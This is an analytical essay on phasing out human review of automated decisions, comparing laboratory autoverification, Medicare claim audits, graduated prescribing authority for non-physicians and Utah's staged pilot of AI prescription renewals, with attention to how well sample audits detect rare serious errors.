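# Phased withdrawal of human review from automated decisions, and whether sample audits detect errors

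## The stages of human review and the argument for reducing it

Phased withdrawal of human review means handing decisions over to an automated system in stages. At first, a qualified person checks every decision before it takes effect. If the results are good enough, people check decisions afterwards, then check only a sample, and eventually may see only the cases the system refers to them. Hospital laboratories have let software release routine blood-test results for more than a decade. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is trying a staged scheme on home health agencies' bills. Since 2026, Utah has applied the idea to prescription renewals through time-limited agreements for automated prescribing.

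Phased withdrawal of human review has also become common advice for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that developers use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements. A phase gate is the condition a system must meet before its operator reduces review to the next stage.

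### Wrong approvals and needless escalations

Such a system can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval is a decision that the system issued but should have refused, changed or handed to a person. A needless escalation is a case that the system handed to a person but could have decided correctly itself.

Laboratories that automate the release of test results have to deal with both wrong approvals and needless escalations. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes software at a Beijing hospital that releases thyroid results if they pass a set of rules and holds the rest for a technologist. The software makes a wrong approval when it releases a result that a technologist would have stopped, and a needless escalation when it holds one that a technologist would have released. Staff rechecked 381 held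 cases and found that 36 (9.4%) had broken only a limit on the range of values. They judged some of those limits too tight and widened them, and the share of specimens released without review rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. Widening the limits cannot remove any wrong approvals and may add some, because the software still releases everything it released before, along with results that a technologist used to review.

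Needless escalations are also easier to detect than wrong approvals, because a person reviews each one. The review wastes a few minutes, but it lets the operator count these errors. A wrong approval looks exactly like a right one until somebody checks it or somebody is harmed.

Wrong approvals also differ in severity. Renewing a prescription for 30 days instead of 90 is a nuisance that a pharmacist can correct, but renewing a blood thinner for a patient who has begun to bleed internally may kill them. Both count as one error, so a system that is right 99.9% of the time can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the remaining 0.1% consists of. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) make this point about clinical systems in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, noting that average quality may be acceptable while the worst errors fall in the high-risk cases.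 Common trivial errors show up even in a small sample, and the operator can fix them after a few complaints. A rare severe error may do serious harm the first time it occurs, before the operator has enough cases to learn from.

Suppose a hypothetical service renews repeat prescriptions. It makes 1,000 decisions a month, and 1 in 1,000 is a serious wrong approval, meaning one that could put the patient in hospital. The service therefore makes an average of one such error a month, or twelve a year, though by chance some months will have none and others two or three. Nobody at the service knows this rate, and the purpose of the review is to find it.

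Checking all 1,000 decisions would take about 32 hours a month if each check took as long as renewing a long-term prescription. Leite-Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Time optimization in primary care*, timed eight Portuguese general practitioners over 100 renewals and found an average of 1 minute 55 seconds each. The estimate is rough, because checking a machine's proposal may be faster or slower than renewing a prescription oneself.

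### What each stage can prevent and what it can only discover

Before a system makes any decisions, its operator can run it without acting on its output. In medicine this is called a silent trial, or shadow mode. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, defines a silent trial as one in which a frozen system runs on live clinical data while its predictions are hidden from clinicians and do not influence care. People still make every decision, so the system cannot harm anyone, and the trial can reveal only the mistakes the system would have made.

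Those mistakes can be large. The model in *The silent trial* predicted which infants had a kidney swollen by an obstruction. In development it scored 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but on new patients, in real time, it scored 0.50. The mix of ages and of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the hospital's image format had changed. After corrections the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91, and no infant's treatment had depended on the failed version. Hiding the output also rules out automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives this as a merit of shadow mode in Britain's National Health Service. But people must still make every decision during a silent trial, the two sets of answers have to be compared,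 and nobody gets served any sooner. The trial also can't show how people will behave once they see the output. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore holds that success in silence does not by itself justify live use, and calls for acceptance criteria set in advance, named owners and a way to reverse every transition.

Review before issue is the stage at which the system's decisions begin to count, but each one waits until a qualified person has checked it. Pharmacy has long had a similar check. eCFR's *Prospective drug review* reproduces the federal rules on this for Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. States must provide for a review before each prescription reaches the patient, including screening for problems such as duplicate drugs, interactions, allergies and wrong doses. Review at this stage can prevent the harm from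 any wrong approval that the reviewer recognises, which in the running example means up to twelve serious cases a year. It takes the full 32 hours a month, and the patient has to wait for the reviewer as well as the machine.

Some operators combine the silent run with this stage. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish university hospital where the laboratory's software marked in a separate column whether it would have released each result and, if not, which rule blocked it. Validation took about six months and covered roughly 1.3 million results before the software handled all the tests.

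Under review after issue, a person still checks every decision, but only once it has taken effect. The patient no longer waits, and the reviewing takes as many hours as before. There is some evidence for this from medical billing. Congress's audit office, GAO (2016), reported that Medicare's administrators, their contractors and provider organisations saw few significant differences between the work of reviewing claims before payment and after it. However, a wrong decision can now do harm before anyone catches it. A reviewer who finds a wrong approval the next morning can ring the patient, which may be soon enough if the danger builds up slowly, but is too late if the first tablet does the damage. Wrong payments are easier to reverse, but Medicare's contractors still have to recover them from whoever received them, a process known as "pay and chase", according to MedPAC's *Medicare payment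 operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by the commission that advises Congress on the programme.

Later review can still protect future patients. Medicaid's rules require a review of past claims in addition to the pharmacist's check. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Retrospective drug use review* requires states to examine claims data at least quarterly for patterns of fraud, overuse and unnecessary care. A pattern that involves many patients is hard for a pharmacist to see when checking one prescription at a time.

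In a sample audit, a reviewer checks only a share of the decisions, called the sampling fraction, after they have been made. Checking takes the invented service about three hours a month at a fraction of 10% and about an hour and a half at 5%, compared with 32 hours for checking all decisions. For patients in the sample, the audit prevents no more than review after issue does, and for other patients it does nothing directly. It yields an estimate of how often the system errs, plus any individual errors that happen to be in the sample. At 10%, the auditor checks a hundred files a month and may miss the month's one serious wrong approval by chance.

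Medicare uses sampling for both purposes. Its auditors sampled about 37,500 claims in 2025 to estimate improper payments. The programme processed more than 1.1 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year, so the sample was roughly one claim in 30,000. The staged scheme for home health agencies, which MedPAC also describes, sets the level of review for each agency. An agency begins with review of all its claims, either before it submits them or after payment. If it shows six months of compliance, it can keep full advance review, switch to spot checks on 5% of claims before payment, or switch to review of a random sample after payment. The 5% check is a hybrid because it can still stop improper payments among the claims it covers.

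The Beijing laboratory also checked a sample. In the trial run, two senior technologists reread 151 of the 4,540 results that the software had passed, or one in thirty, and found none they would have stopped. Gao and colleagues are inconsistent about how many results were reviewed. Their methods section describes a review of every result in the trial, but their findings cover only the sample.

At the furthest stage, people review only escalated cases. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical triggers for AI agents, such as sensitive data, irreversible actions or confidence below a threshold. Reviewing escalated cases prevents harm in those cases, but wrong automatic approvals are by definition not among them. Without a sample audit as well, the operator learns of a wrong approval only through a complaint, an alert pharmacist or an injury. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical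 Alignment of Medical AI* adds that deciding a patient is a simple case is itself a high-stakes clinical decision. What looks like ordinary pneumonia may be the start of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

The work left for reviewers at this last stage depends on how much the system escalates, which can be a lot even when the software releases most results. In the Turkish laboratory, the software released 71% of individual test results unaided, but the share was only 21% when counted by blood tube, presumably because one held result is enough to keep a tube in the specialist's queue.

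### Why operators want less review, and why others resist

Thirty-two hours of review a month is manageable, but the hours grow with volume. A service with a hundred times the traffic would need about twenty full-time doctors to review what its software had already decided, and many places could not hire them. Çinpolat cites a shortage of specialists and technicians as a reason to automate, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives provider shortages and cost barriers as the problem that automated renewal addresses.

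Delay matters at least as much to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts waits of several weeks or months for a new-patient appointment with minutes for an automated renewal, and adds that going without medicines also harms patients. A founder of Doctronic, the company behind the renewals, told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than half an hour. Measured gains in laboratories are more mixed. In Beijing the median time to a result fell from 122 to 89 minutes. In the Turkish hospital it fell by 12 minutes for routine tests and 6 for emergency ones, and the share of results that missed their time target fell from 6.4% to 5.8%.

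Reviewers' attention also fades. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, another laboratory study, cites mistakes by tired technologists as a reason to cut manual checks. One doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* said of AI output, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore." People who use coding agents reduce their checks on their own initiative. The Decoder reported, from data published by the AI company Anthropic, that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and that users grant it more freedom as they gain experience.

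If reviewers' attention fades until they approve everything, an operator can argue that the review adds cost but no safety and may as well end. A critic can answer that the system has already been running without real review, and that its good record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise argues that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

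People who resist withdrawing human review seldom oppose automation itself. Experts who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) did not oppose AI prescribing, but they wanted it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take exams for years before they can practise. Others worry about particular failures. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* mentions concerns that the system could miss subtle clinical signs or drug interactions that a physician would catch, and that patients with addictions could learn what to tell it. The Utah office concedes that missing patient information does the most damage in long-term illness, which is the field the automated renewals serve. In some fields, the law decides the question, however capable the system is. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a 2026 interview study, includes a defence case in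 which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

### The argument for withdrawal

The same interviews, reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), include an informal argument for withdrawing review. One practitioner, speaking of the energy industry, said that people should be in the loop at the start and that, as confidence builds, "we can incrementally release the human". *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument, in which human intervention decreases as agents behave consistently and predictably, under defined rules for escalation. Neither paper explains why a good record under review should make it safe to review less. The full argument needs four premises.

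1. Reviewers notice errors. When a wrong approval came before a reviewer, the reviewer would normally have recognised it as wrong.
2. Reviewers examined enough cases. The review phase took in so many decisions, of sufficiently varied kinds, that an unacceptable error rate would have shown.
3. The later sample audit would find the errors that remain.
4. The operator would restore review in time if the system or its cases changed.

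Conclusion: a system that has passed its review phase is safe to run with less review.

Suppose the doctors at the invented service have read several hundred renewals and found no serious wrong approval. A safe system would produce that record, but so would a dangerous one if the doctors missed a bad renewal or if none had yet come up. The premises about alertness and the number of cases are meant to exclude these possibilities. How many cases are enough depends on how rare an error the service needs to rule out. The audit is a second defence against errors that get past the gate.

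The premise about restoring review concerns changes after the review phase. A developer may update the model, or the service may begin to attract older and sicker patients than those in the review phase, much as the infants in the kidney trial differed from those in the development data. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a design for AI agents that gain autonomy one skill at a time, deliberately makes autonomy harder to gain than to lose. An agent moves to a freer tier only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but it is demoted automatically as soon as quality drops.

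## How prescribing authority was widened in steps for human practitioners

Designs in which software gains autonomy as it proves reliable follow the pattern of graduated authority, which medicine has long used for people. A person's permission to act widens as their record of supervised work grows. A medical student first watches, then treats patients with a doctor in the room, later with a doctor within call, and eventually alone. Governments have used the same pattern to let psychologists, nurses and pharmacists prescribe drugs, which had mostly been doctors' work. These schemes are the closest precedents for letting a program renew prescriptions, and their records show what persuaded supervisors to reduce their oversight.

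### Entrustment levels in medical training

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, introduced the now commonly used term "entrustable professional activity" for a unit of clinical work, such as newborn care, that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who has shown they can do it. For each activity, supervisors rate how much supervision the trainee still needs. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, which covers the training of radiation technologists in Taiwan, uses a five-level scale. At level 1 the trainee only observes. At level 2 the trainee works jointly with a supervisor, or alone while the supervisor stands by. At level 3 supervision becomes indirect, and the supervisor checks everything at first, then only key items, then key items only if needed. At level 4 the trainee works independently, and at level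 5 the trainee can teach others.

At Level 3, a supervisor checks only key items, chosen because a mistake there would matter most. Moving software from full review to a sample audit is similar, except that an auditor who draws one decision in ten at random, regardless of the stakes, leaves most of the dangerous cases unread.

A supervisor who entrusts a student with a task is also predicting how the student will perform. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* used a scale that ten Cate developed with Chen and van den Broek. Supervisors had to say how far they would trust a student at the next patient encounter, based on what they had directly observed. Anyone who reduces review of a program because of its record is making the same kind of prediction.

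Supervisors make the forecast separately for each activity, and the results can differ widely for the same people. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, 98% of graduating paediatric residents (doctors completing their specialist training) had reached unsupervised practice in newborn care, but only 53% had in behavioural and mental health. By the same reasoning, a program's good record on blood-pressure tablets does not justify reducing human review of its antidepressant prescriptions.

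### The psychologists who learned to prescribe

Clinical psychologists in the United States treat mental illness without a medical degree, and historically they could not prescribe drugs. In 1991 the Defense Department began a project to train some of its own psychologists to prescribe. According to GAO's *Prescribing Psychologists* (1999), 13 people entered and 10 had graduated by the time the project closed in June 1997. The first class spent two years in the classroom and one on the wards, and later classes spent one year in each setting.

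The American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, which the department hired as outside evaluator, gives the fullest account of the supervision in its final report, *DoD Prescribing Psychologists* (1998). The first trainees needed a psychiatrist's signature on every medication order before it was issued. After graduation, each psychologist worked under a supervising psychiatrist, called a proctor. Guidelines issued in 1995 suggested a year of this supervision, with closer review for some decisions than others. Before starting or stopping a drug, the graduate had to discuss the case with a physician or have the physician see the patient. When the graduate adjusted a dose or monitored a stable patient, the physician only had to read the chart afterwards. The guidelines also limited graduates to a list of drugs and to patients aged 18 to 65 without unstable medical conditions.

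Graduates who gained independent status moved to their hospitals' standard check, a review of about 10% of the charts of patients on medication. This sample audit covered the same fraction of cases as the larger of the two audits at the invented renewal service. Half the graduates had reached this stage by spring 1998. By the time of GAO's report, seven were fully independent and an eighth was independent for outpatients only.

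The project's evaluators found that the department had no agreed steps for moving graduates from 100% supervision to independence, so the outcome depended on who was in charge locally. Two graduates were still under proctors after three years, although the evaluators considered them as safe as their peers. One graduate's proctor seemed comfortable with ending the arrangement, but the head of the base's mental health unit refused because there was no precedent in civilian practice. By then, this graduate's supervision had shrunk to the usual 10% chart review and about five minutes of conversation a week. Both graduates were about to become independent anyway, because the military was moving them to posts with no psychiatrist on site. *Entrustable professional activities versus competencies and skills* describes a similar problem in medical training, in which supervisors have less reason to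 assess carefully whether a trainee is ready if the rules require supervision regardless of ability.

The supervisors who relaxed their oversight relied heavily on whether graduates recognised the limits of their own knowledge, which the proctor in the disputed case called his main criterion. Supervisors rated the graduates' medical knowledge at roughly the level of a third- or fourth-year medical student, and nearly everyone agreed that they were medically weaker than psychiatrists. The evaluators still judged them safe, because no patient had suffered an adverse effect and the graduates knew when to consult a physician. The equivalent skill in a program is escalating cases to a human reviewer when it should not decide them alone.

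There was less evidence on errors. The evaluators read 14 recent charts per graduate, about 140 in all, and interviewed supervisors and administrators. If one chart in 1,000 contained a serious error, 140 charts would contain none about 87% of the time, so finding none could not have ruled out the error rate assumed for the renewal service. GAO relied mainly on the clinical supervisors, who all rated the care as good and reported no adverse outcomes. It also looked into allegations from two people involved in overseeing or evaluating the project. It found enough evidence to support only one allegation, which the hospital's chief of medical staff considered insignificant.

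The graduates' cases covered only a small part of psychiatry. Most of the patients they medicated had depression, anxiety or adjustment disorders, and most of the drugs were newer antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs. Many of the psychiatrists and other physicians the evaluators met, and some graduates, doubted that the results would carry over to civilian practice, where a psychologist might have no medical team nearby.

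Congress ended the project for other reasons. GAO's 1997 report *Prescribing Psychologists in DOD* put the cost at about $610,000 per graduate in a health system that already had more psychiatrists than it needed. Staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee later told GAO that the committee had used this report in deciding not to revive the project.

### Wider authority for whole professions

California's Health Workforce Pilot Projects, which began in 1972, test whether a whole profession should be allowed to do more, whereas the Defense Department widened authority for ten named people. The California Health and Safety Code's *Health Manpower Pilot Projects* (2007) exempts approved, publicly evaluated pilots from the laws that reserve medical tasks for particular professions. Today this would count as a regulatory sandbox, a legal scheme that relaxes named rules for one participant, for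 a limited time and under supervision. According to the *Health Workforce Pilot Projects Program Overview* from HCAI, the state agency in charge, the agency sends each application to the licensing boards and professional associations and holds a public meeting. Approved projects receive site visits and submit progress reports, and sponsors can ask for an extension each year. By the agency's count, 77 of the 121 projects it approved led to a change in the law.

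Ten of the pilots concerned prescribing and dispensing. A 1977 law authorised five for nurses, three for physician assistants and two for pharmacists, and the pilots ran until 1983 (Wides and Dower, 2010, *A Review of California Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development*). Wides and Dower report "very low error rates", without a figure, and encouraging results from the supervising physicians. The California Medical Association objected in 1980 and again in 1982 that the evaluation was inadequate. The objection had merit if the error rates also came from the supervising physicians, who could count only the mistakes they noticed.

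Wides and Dower conclude that good pilot results were never enough by themselves to change the law. Pharmacists and physician assistants gained their new powers in 1983, but nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced clinical training, did not gain theirs until 1986. In the meantime, the medical association outspent the nurses' association by more than $200,000 a year to defeat the nurses' bills.

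Many states now require nurse practitioners to practice for a set time before they can work more independently. California's Assembly Bill 890, passed in 2020, created two new categories of nurse practitioner, and National Law Review lists it among measures that widen clinicians' roles in response to staff shortages. The law requires three years or 4,600 hours of practice before a nurse practitioner can work without a physician's written protocols in a clinic or hospital that also has physicians, and another three years before they can work independently elsewhere. New York sets its threshold at 3,600 hours. Hours are easy to verify, and supervisors can use that time to spot a bad prescriber. But neither law requires anyone to count mistakes, so two nurse practitioners can qualify after the same number of hours with very different error records.

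Graham-Clarke, Rushton and colleagues (2019), in *Non-medical prescribing in the United Kingdom National Health Service*, trace Britain's move from supplementary to independent prescribing. A supplementary prescriber could prescribe only what appeared in a plan agreed with the patient's doctor, who kept responsibility for the diagnosis. The first nurses qualified as supplementary prescribers in 2003 and the first pharmacists in 2004. In 2006 Parliament authorised independent prescribers, who assess the patient, make the diagnosis and are responsible for the result. The government introduced this second step after only two or three years because the agreed plans suited long-term illness but hampered urgent care. Its stated aim was better access to medicines.

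The national evaluation came afterwards, between 2008 and 2010. Latter, Blenkinsopp and colleagues surveyed prescribers and patients, analysed national data on safety incidents and had raters judge whether prescriptions at selected sites were appropriate (*Evaluation of nurse and pharmacist independent prescribing*, 2010). They concluded that the prescribing was safe and clinically appropriate overall, with some weakness in assessment and diagnosis. They also found that local health organisations were more likely to have a system for dealing with poor performers in hospital care than in primary care, although most of these nurses and pharmacists worked in primary care.

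Britain widened prescribing authority further in 2026. Most newly qualified pharmacists now start work as independent prescribers, according to the Royal College of Pharmacy (2026), which has introduced a programme of supervised development to follow registration. Britain therefore relies on training and the profession's record, instead of requiring each new pharmacist to build up a record in practice before qualifying to prescribe.

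### How the new prescribers compare with doctors

None of these gates depended on a measured error rate, so the best evidence on safety comes from studies that compare the new prescribers with doctors. Cochrane's *Prescribing roles for health professionals other than doctors* pooled 46 studies up to July 2016, with 37,337 participants. Patients of nurse and pharmacist prescribers did about as well as doctors' patients, and better on some measures. After a year, their systolic blood pressure was about 5 mmHg lower on average. However, prescribing was only one part of the care in many of these studies, and the nurses and pharmacists could often consult a doctor. The review found little difference in adverse events, but with low confidence because many studies reported them poorly.

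Ten years later the evidence on pharmacists was still weak. *Effectiveness and safety of pharmacist prescribing* (Teahan, Sharp and colleagues, 2026) covered 39 studies with 153 outcomes. Pharmacists did significantly better on 46 outcomes and other prescribers on 4, while 74 showed no significant difference and the rest had no statistical test. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 11 outcomes and very low for the other 142.

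These results make it unlikely that nurses and pharmacists are much worse than doctors at managing common long-term conditions. They are weak evidence about rare, severe mistakes, because one fatal drug combination among several thousand patients would hardly change a trial's average blood pressure. Neither review compared fully supervised prescribers with similar prescribers who had less supervision, so the effect of withdrawing supervision remains untested.

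### Licensing people and licensing software

Some researchers want to extend the human model to AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether AI should need a licence, as clinicians do. They wrote while a bill to let AI prescribe without human sign-off was before Congress. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, "digital boards" would hear complaints under their scheme and could suspend a system. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable while a licence was restricted, and liability would shift to the developer as the system gained autonomy. Penn LDI also describes an example in which a system must match the median human score on the US medical licensing exams, then work for a time with clinicians reviewing its cases. It then receives a renewable licence for a defined scope,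 which still excludes prescribing without a clinician. Supporters of licensing need not support every staged scheme, and Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, urges wariness about Utah's time-limited agreements for automated prescribing.

Supervisors of human practitioners assume a good deal that they never test. The military psychologists came to the project with doctorates, licences and clinical experience, so their supervisors could assume they would notice if a patient was confused or drunk. That assumption is risky with software. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (2026) points out that a model can pass exam questions and still fail on local protocols or incomplete information. Several hundred correct routine renewals are therefore weaker evidence that a program will handle an unusual case correctly than that a doctor will.

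People also have a personal reason to be careful. A psychologist who harms a patient through carelessness may lose their licence and livelihood. These penalties can't be applied to a program, so the pressure has to fall on the company that built it or the clinic that uses it.

Copying makes a program's mistakes more dangerous because every copy has the same flaw, which exposes all its patients at once. The busiest of the ten graduates handled 185 cases a month. If that graduate had routinely forgotten to ask about kidney disease, the harm would have been limited to that graduate's own patients, and the other nine would probably not have had the same habit.

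But copying also makes each reviewed decision more informative. The outside evaluators had to judge each psychologist on 14 charts, because one person's good work proves little about another's. If reviewers check 140 decisions by a single version of a program, all 140 are evidence about every copy. That evidence stops applying when the developer replaces the version, which can happen overnight, whereas a doctor's prescribing habits usually change over years.

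Software is also easier to examine. Some of the evaluators found one psychologist's charts sparse and wanted more explanation of the drug choices, whereas a program can log every input and output. Its operator can also test it on thousands of stored cases, including dangerous combinations that might never arise during a review phase, and repeat the test after each update. The psychologists, by comparison, sat one set of examinations a year. But neither logs nor retesting will reveal a symptom that the patient never mentioned or that nobody entered.

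Defenders of automated prescribing can reply that nobody ever audited human prescribers this closely, and the history largely supports them. The 10% chart review was the ordinary check on medication cases in the military hospitals. In Britain, participants in a workshop held by Latter and colleagues were still asking in 2010 for a common quality assurance system for all prescribers, including doctors. A regulator who requires proof that software makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 decisions is setting a standard that none of these human schemes was shown to meet.

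The reply is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't show that the software is safe. Nobody can tell whether a program matches the human error rate if that rate was never measured, and an untested 10% chart review doesn't prove that a 10% audit finds rare errors. The psychologists' supervisors had better evidence that their graduates knew when to ask for help. An operator can collect the same kind of evidence about a program by giving it cases it should escalate and counting how many it decides itself.

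## Utah's time-limited agreements for automated prescribing

Utah is testing clinical software that its licensing rules don't yet allow, much as California's pilot law tested prescribing by nurses and pharmacists. A state office signs a contract with a company, the licensing authority agrees not to enforce certain rules for a year, and the company reports its results. By October 2026 the state had approved five clinical agreements. Three let a program renew existing prescriptions, one lets a program write new prescriptions for acne creams, and one lets a program plan physiotherapy. All five start with human review and reduce it in stages.

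### What a mitigation agreement waives

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (Senate Bill 149, 2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and authorized it to sign mitigation agreements, contracts in which the state agrees not to enforce named rules against one company. To qualify, a company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that the likely benefits may outweigh the risks, and that the scale of the test is proportionate to those risks. The agreement must list the rules waived, the safeguards, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. The office must carry out regular audits while the agreement lasts.

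The office can grant a waiver only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. For prescribing, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors and pharmacists. Only the legislature or the agency can change the rule itself. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating.

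The first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, a company that offers AI health chats and video visits with doctors. The parties signed it in October 2025, although the published copy is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Practising medicine without a licence is normally unlawful in Utah, and a program has no licence, so the division agreed not to enforce that rule when Doctronic's program renews a prescription within the agreed limits. It also relaxed some telehealth rules. For example, the program does not have to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, although Doctronic promises in its own plan to log every decision for later review.

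Every renewal goes out under a licensed doctor's name, even in the later stages, when no doctor has reviewed it first. In a further waiver, the division agreed not to discipline that doctor for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers. The office still assures the public that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". That is only partly true, because the threat of losing a licence is one reason to trust a human prescriber, and here the state has agreed not to use it against the only person named on the prescription.

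Patients keep all their legal remedies, so someone harmed by a bad renewal can still sue. The office says its agreements require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure. Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws also stay in force. Before discussing a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain.

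A state cannot waive federal law either. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the federal limits on the pilots, including the rules on controlled substances and the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over medical devices. Utah maintains that its agreements concern only state practice law and do not interfere with the FDA. The office says it coordinates with federal agencies but does not say whether the FDA regards a prescribing program as a medical device. A company with Utah's permission could therefore still face that question from the FDA.

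Each agreement initially lasts up to 12 months. The original law allowed one 12-month extension, and the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) raised the limit to two, so a pilot can now run for up to three years. Doctronic's contract predates the change and allows only one extension. Its first year ended in October 2026, and the office describes any continuation as a new decision, not an automatic renewal.

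Either side can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary rules apply again. For lesser failings, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the company cannot produce an adequate plan. The agreement does not specify how many errors, or what kind, would require doctors to resume reviewing every renewal.

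### How the Doctronic pilot works

A patient who wants a renewal opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. The patient then answers questions about why they take the medicine, whether it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the program's clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The program is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

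The signed agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, licensed physicians review every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the renewal is sent. From then on, the company reviews 5–10% of renewals each month, analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews the whole system once a year. The agreement does not cap the number of patients in this last phase. It also sets no deadline for the second-phase reviews, although officials later wrote that these would take place soon after the prescription went out.

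The program must escalate a case to a physician in several situations:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The patient's information conflicts.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication related to the medicine.
- The case is more complex than a set threshold allows.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The contract does not define the threshold for complexity. The quarterly analysis covers only cases that the program escalated, so it cannot show how many others it should have escalated. The supervisors of the military psychologists cared most about the ability to recognize when to ask for help.

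Doctronic also promised to have a language model check every patient interaction, which would cover all the renewals rather than a monthly sample. But the contract gives no figure for how many errors the model finds, and the model may miss the same kinds of errors that the program it checks makes.

The agreed list has 192 medicines in nine classes. Many are hard to misuse, such as vitamin E, melatonin and allergy tablets. Others, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can do serious harm if the patient's condition has changed. The list excludes controlled substances and warfarin, an older blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one medicine, reviewers would see an average of 1.3 cases per drug. Since a few common drugs would account for most requests, the first phase could have ended before a doctor had checked any renewals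 for many of the listed drugs.

The contract lists benchmarks for each phase but sets no passing score for any of them. In the first phase, Doctronic measures how many eligible requests the program approves without changes, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully. The second phase adds how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. Several of these measures have little to do with safety. For example, a program that approved every request would have a perfect approval rate. Only physicians' agreement and pharmacists' requests for a physician relate directly to wrong approvals.

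Officials have not since supplied the missing pass marks. In 2026 the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the office refused the state medical board's request to suspend the pilot. Their letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), requires the program to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase but does not define the term. It explains that reviewers analyse each disagreement between physician and program and grade its risk on a published scale, which is more informative than a count. The office also says that it publishes agreements so that the public can see the standard a company must meet, but in Doctronic's case the public can see only what the company measures, not what result would count as passing.

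Doctronic's monthly reports to the office must give the numbers of requests accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. They must also include complaints, any adverse outcome the company learns of, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company's own physicians supply much of this information. According to the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office and the company agreed to collect the main safety figures first and add economic and public health outcomes later.

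### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per drug group

Public descriptions of the first phase differ widely in how much review it involves. Under the signed agreement, the phase covers the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, describes physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would make the review phase much longer.

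The office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the pilot originally moved to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Under an amended rule, each group of medicines moves separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The office gives no date for the amendment. Its account of the original rule also differs slightly from the contract, which counts patients. A patient who renews three medicines counts once under the contract, but three times if the office counts prescriptions.

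The contract allows the office's director to amend the company's plan in writing after consulting the division. The state can therefore tighten or loosen a phase gate in the middle of a pilot without negotiating a new agreement. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

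The new rule is considerably stricter. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, physicians must check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can leave the first phase. Under the old rule, blood pressure and cholesterol drugs could have supplied most of the 250 cases, and blood thinners would have left the first phase with them. Now blood thinners need 250 checked cases of their own, much as the paediatric residents earned trust separately for newborn care and for mental health.

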